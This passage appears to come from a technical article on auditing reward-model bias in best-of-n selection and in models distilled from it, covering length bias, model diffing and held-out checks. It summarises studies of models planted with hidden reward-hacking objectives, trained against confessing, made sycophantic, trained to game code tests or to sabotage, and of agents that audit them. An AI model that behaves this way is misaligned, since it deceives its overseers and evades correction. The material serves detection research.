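The longest answer won by 0.6, but it is wrong. The answers rank in the same order by score as by length, which would happen in only one of 40,320 logs if score and length were unrelated. When the choice is replayed with different numbers of candidates, the average length of the returned answer rises from 148 words with one candidate to 204 with two, 261 with four and 310 with all eight. With the length penalty, the correct 110-word answer wins.

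This is good evidence that score and length go together on this prompt, but length may not be the cause. Longer answers might contain more safety warnings, and the reward model might give higher scores for those. An auditor can test this by padding the 110-word answer with empty phrases and scoring it again. The auditor should also check many more prompts. If length were unrelated to score, the longest of eight candidates would win on about 125 prompts in 1,000, so 250 wins would be far more than chance could explain.

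Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, rescored candidates this way with five reward models. They found the direction in each model's activations that separated long correct answers from short ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. On 512 new chat prompts with 64 candidates each, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The selected answers also had a higher length-adjusted win rate with four of the five reward models. Average best-of-n accuracy on mathematics problems hardly changed, rising from 62.1% to 62.8%.

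Reward models can be biased for or against long answers. An older one from OpenAssistant favoured them, while several newer ones penalized length so much that they preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Gui and colleagues used the OpenAssistant model to rank answers for BoNBoN, but BoNBoN's dialogue answers stayed close to their original length. A bias that shows up on one set of prompts may matter little on another, so it is worth checking logs from actual use.

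The analysis also has to compare answers to the same prompt, as best-of-n does, because pooling answers across prompts can hide a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested an earlier method for removing length bias. When they pooled answers to all the chat prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

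### What the log leaves out

A log records that an answer scored 3.6 but not why, because the reward model is a neural network that nobody can fully interpret. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a more readable reward model, which scores answers on a rubric of named behaviours, each with its own weight. When the researchers fitted it to preferences from a Gemma model, sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. Developers can see such a weight and require it to be zero or negative, whereas in an ordinary reward model the same bias would be spread over many parameters.

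Developers may find a bias that they can't remove. Fein and colleagues took questions on which reward models normally ranked the correct answer first and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations had worked for length bias, but it reduced this bias only with side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

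The log also contains little information about how the reference model produced its candidates. It includes any reasoning the model wrote down, but not the computation that produced the text. If the model has a fault in 95% of its answers, all eight candidates have it 66% of the time, and an auditor then can't detect it by comparing their scores. The candidates can still expose rarer faults. A fault that appears once in 1,000 draws should appear about eight times in a log of 1,000 prompts with eight candidates each, but only about once if there is one draw per prompt.

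Records are useful only if the operator keeps them and someone reads them. A service with a million queries a day would produce eight million candidates at n = 8, far too many for people to review. The operator could flag prompts where a second reward model would have chosen a different winner, and have people read a sample of those. Rejected candidates may also contain private information from the user's prompt, which can limit how long the operator may store them.

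Developers of a distilled model can keep the same kind of log for the training prompts, showing which answers the reward model favoured. But rescoring those candidates with a corrected reward model shows only which answers would have gone into the training set. To find out how the distilled model would have behaved, the developers would have to train it again.

### Comparing the model before and after training

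The most direct way to audit a distilled model is to compare its answers with the reference model's. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that doesn't require the auditor to know what to look for:

1. Collect answers from both models to the same 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Have a language model describe how each pair of answers differs.
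3. Group similar descriptions and summarize each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".
4. Have a judge model check the hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

The method detected harmful advice from a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the difference appeared on only 3.4% of prompts. It also showed that the fine-tuning had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68. It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, because the model never expressed that assumption in its answers to these prompts. Since the method needs only answers, it could also compare best-of-n directly with the model trained to imitate it.

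An auditor with access to the weights can look for changes that don't appear in the answers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They subtracted one set of internal activations from the other at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. They then translated the average difference into related words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and adding the difference turned answers to unrelated prompts into baking instructions.

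Minder and colleagues gave this activation data to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation data. The first agent identified more specific details in 30% of the models, and the second in 1%.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a model distilled from best-of-n. The 33 models had learned from narrow datasets in which every example shared a theme, and broad chat training left few or no detectable traces. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data made the agents fail. Winning answers usually cover many subjects and may share only a slight tendency, such as extra length.

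### Recovering the ranking from probabilities

A perfect copy of best-of-n would contain a readable record of the reward model's ranking. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by nQ^(n−1), where Q is its reward quantile. An auditor who has both models can compute the ratio of the answer's probability under the distilled model to its probability under the reference model, and solve for the quantile:

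ratio = nQ^(n−1)

ratio/n = Q^(n−1)

Q = (ratio/n)^(1/(n−1)).

If training made an answer twice as likely and n = 8, then Q = (2/8)^(1/7) ≈ 0.82, so the answer is at about the 82nd percentile.

| Ratio of probabilities, n = 8 | Implied percentile |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 91 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 38 |

An auditor can estimate an answer's reward percentile without the reward model by comparing the answer's probability before and after the model was trained to imitate best-of-8. An answer whose probability hasn't changed is at the 74th percentile, because best-of-8 makes most answers less likely. To test for a length preference, the auditor could write a short and a padded version of the same answer and compare their estimated percentiles.

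If the trained model copies best-of-n imperfectly, the percentile inferred from the probability ratio can easily be wrong. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so small errors add up. In an answer of 200 tokens, an error of 0.005 nats per token in the same direction amounts to 1 nat. An answer at the 82nd percentile would then appear to be at the 95th or the 71st. A ratio above n proves that the copy isn't exact, because the formula then gives an impossible quantile above 1. Errors may also depend on wording, since Razin and colleagues found that rankings based on probability ratios are often unreliable when answers are paraphrased.

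The auditor also has to know n and how the developers trained the model. If they ran two exact rounds of best-of-8, the effective n is 64, and a ratio of 2 implies the 95th percentile instead of the 82nd, as it would after one round. Any later training, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, changes the ratios again for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Developers can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the weights immediately after distillation.

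Even an accurate ratio shows only how much training changed the likelihood of an answer, not how likely the model is to write it. An answer can become eight times as likely and still appear only once in a billion draws.

An auditor who has the reward model can check whether the ratios between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's are trustworthy. The auditor samples eight new answers per prompt from the reference model and uses the reward model to find the best and worst. The gap between their log probabilities should be wider under the trained model than under the reference model, by an average of 18.15 nats, which is BoNBoN's target. If the average is very different, the copy is inaccurate. The check should use new prompts, because a BoNBoN model may match the target on its training prompts and miss it on others.

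### How often audits find trained-in behaviour

Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) did this with a model trained to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate.

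Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the exercise with AI auditors. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed interpretability tools and a search of the training data to succeed. The value of the search suggests that developers of a distilled model should keep its training set, including the rejected answers. Anthropic also used this exercise while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new case.

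Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

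| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning on winning answers is more like learning from example conversations than like learning from documents.

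Two of the planted behaviours, deferring to users who are wrong and writing code that only passes the given tests, resemble faults that a reward model might favour. The agent found the deference in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. For the coding behaviour, an interpretability tool gave useful evidence by pointing to features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

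Other experiments had higher success rates under easier conditions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The three models had no training in concealment. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search of internal activations for planted goals such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs. However, the search compared ordinary prompts with prompts chosen to bring out the goal, so it tested whether the method could identify a feature when the auditor already knew where to look.

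A model distilled from best-of-n could be easier to audit than the models in *AuditBench*, since nobody would have trained it to hide anything. It could also be harder, because selection tends to shift existing habits slightly instead of adding a new behaviour. An increase in flattery from 30% to 40% of answers is much harder to notice than constant flattery.

None of these studies compares a best-of-n system with its distilled copy. A direct test could start with one reference model and a reward model that has a planted bias, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers would use these to build a best-of-8 system and a distilled model, then adjust the two until both showed the bias equally often. They would also build unbiased versions to measure false alarms. Some auditors would get the selection logs, and others would get the distilled model's weights from before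 and after training. The test would mainly measure how often each group found the bias, how much work it took, and whether the group traced the bias to the reward model. Giving a third group the distilled model and its training log would show how much of any difference comes from the records alone.

### Why both need a check that nobody has optimized

An answer's high reward score is not independent evidence of its quality if the same reward model selected it. The answer selected by best-of-8 has an average reward quantile of 8/9 even if the scores are random numbers. A distilled model that copies the selection accurately has the same average.

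An example shows what a separate check adds. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and an automatic check passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If the system returns only answers that pass, 82% of them are good. Running the same check again passes all of them and adds no information. A different check with the same accuracy and independent errors would reject most of the remaining bad answers, and 95% of the answers that passed both would be good.

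Training on the check can produce better or worse answers than selecting with it. A trained model that passes every time may have learned to give good answers 90% of the time, which would beat selection, or it may have learned only to satisfy the check, with half its answers still bad. The developer needs another check to tell which happened.

With best-of-n selection, the average score of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, still provides some independent evidence about the reference model, because that model was never trained on the score. If this average falls over several weeks, the operator knows that the prompts have become harder or that something else has changed. Distillation trains the model towards high-scoring answers, so its average score doesn't provide the same independent evidence.

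A held-out check is a test or judge that developers haven't used to select answers, train the model or tune n. It should also make different kinds of mistakes from the reward model. A second reward model trained on the same preferences may well share its bias towards confident answers, whereas a factual reference, a program that runs the code or a panel of experts probably won't. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

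An audit has to cover the answers that selection or training produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can always show whether correcting a reward model has removed a bias, moved it to another trait or made the results worse. In their proof, the reward model and the test set stay the same, and the outcome depends on the developer's choice of reference model.

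Lamparth and colleagues also show the problem in a reinforcement learning experiment. A length penalty shortened a small Llama model's average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also became more confident, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended factual questions, though it didn't change on multiple-choice questions. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by running best-of-n or a short training run with at least two reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. With best-of-n, an operator can do much of this testing on saved candidates. Testing a distilled model requires a new training run, and the best-of-n results may not carry over if the model imitates best-of-n inaccurately.

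Held-out checks become biased if developers keep using them to make choices. Suppose a team trains 20 distilled models that are equally good and measures each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The one that scores highest will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, because picking it is a best-of-20 selection. The same bias arises when an operator tries many values of n and keeps the one with the best result. In either case, a second set of prompts and judgments gives an unbiased estimate if nobody consults it until the choice is final.
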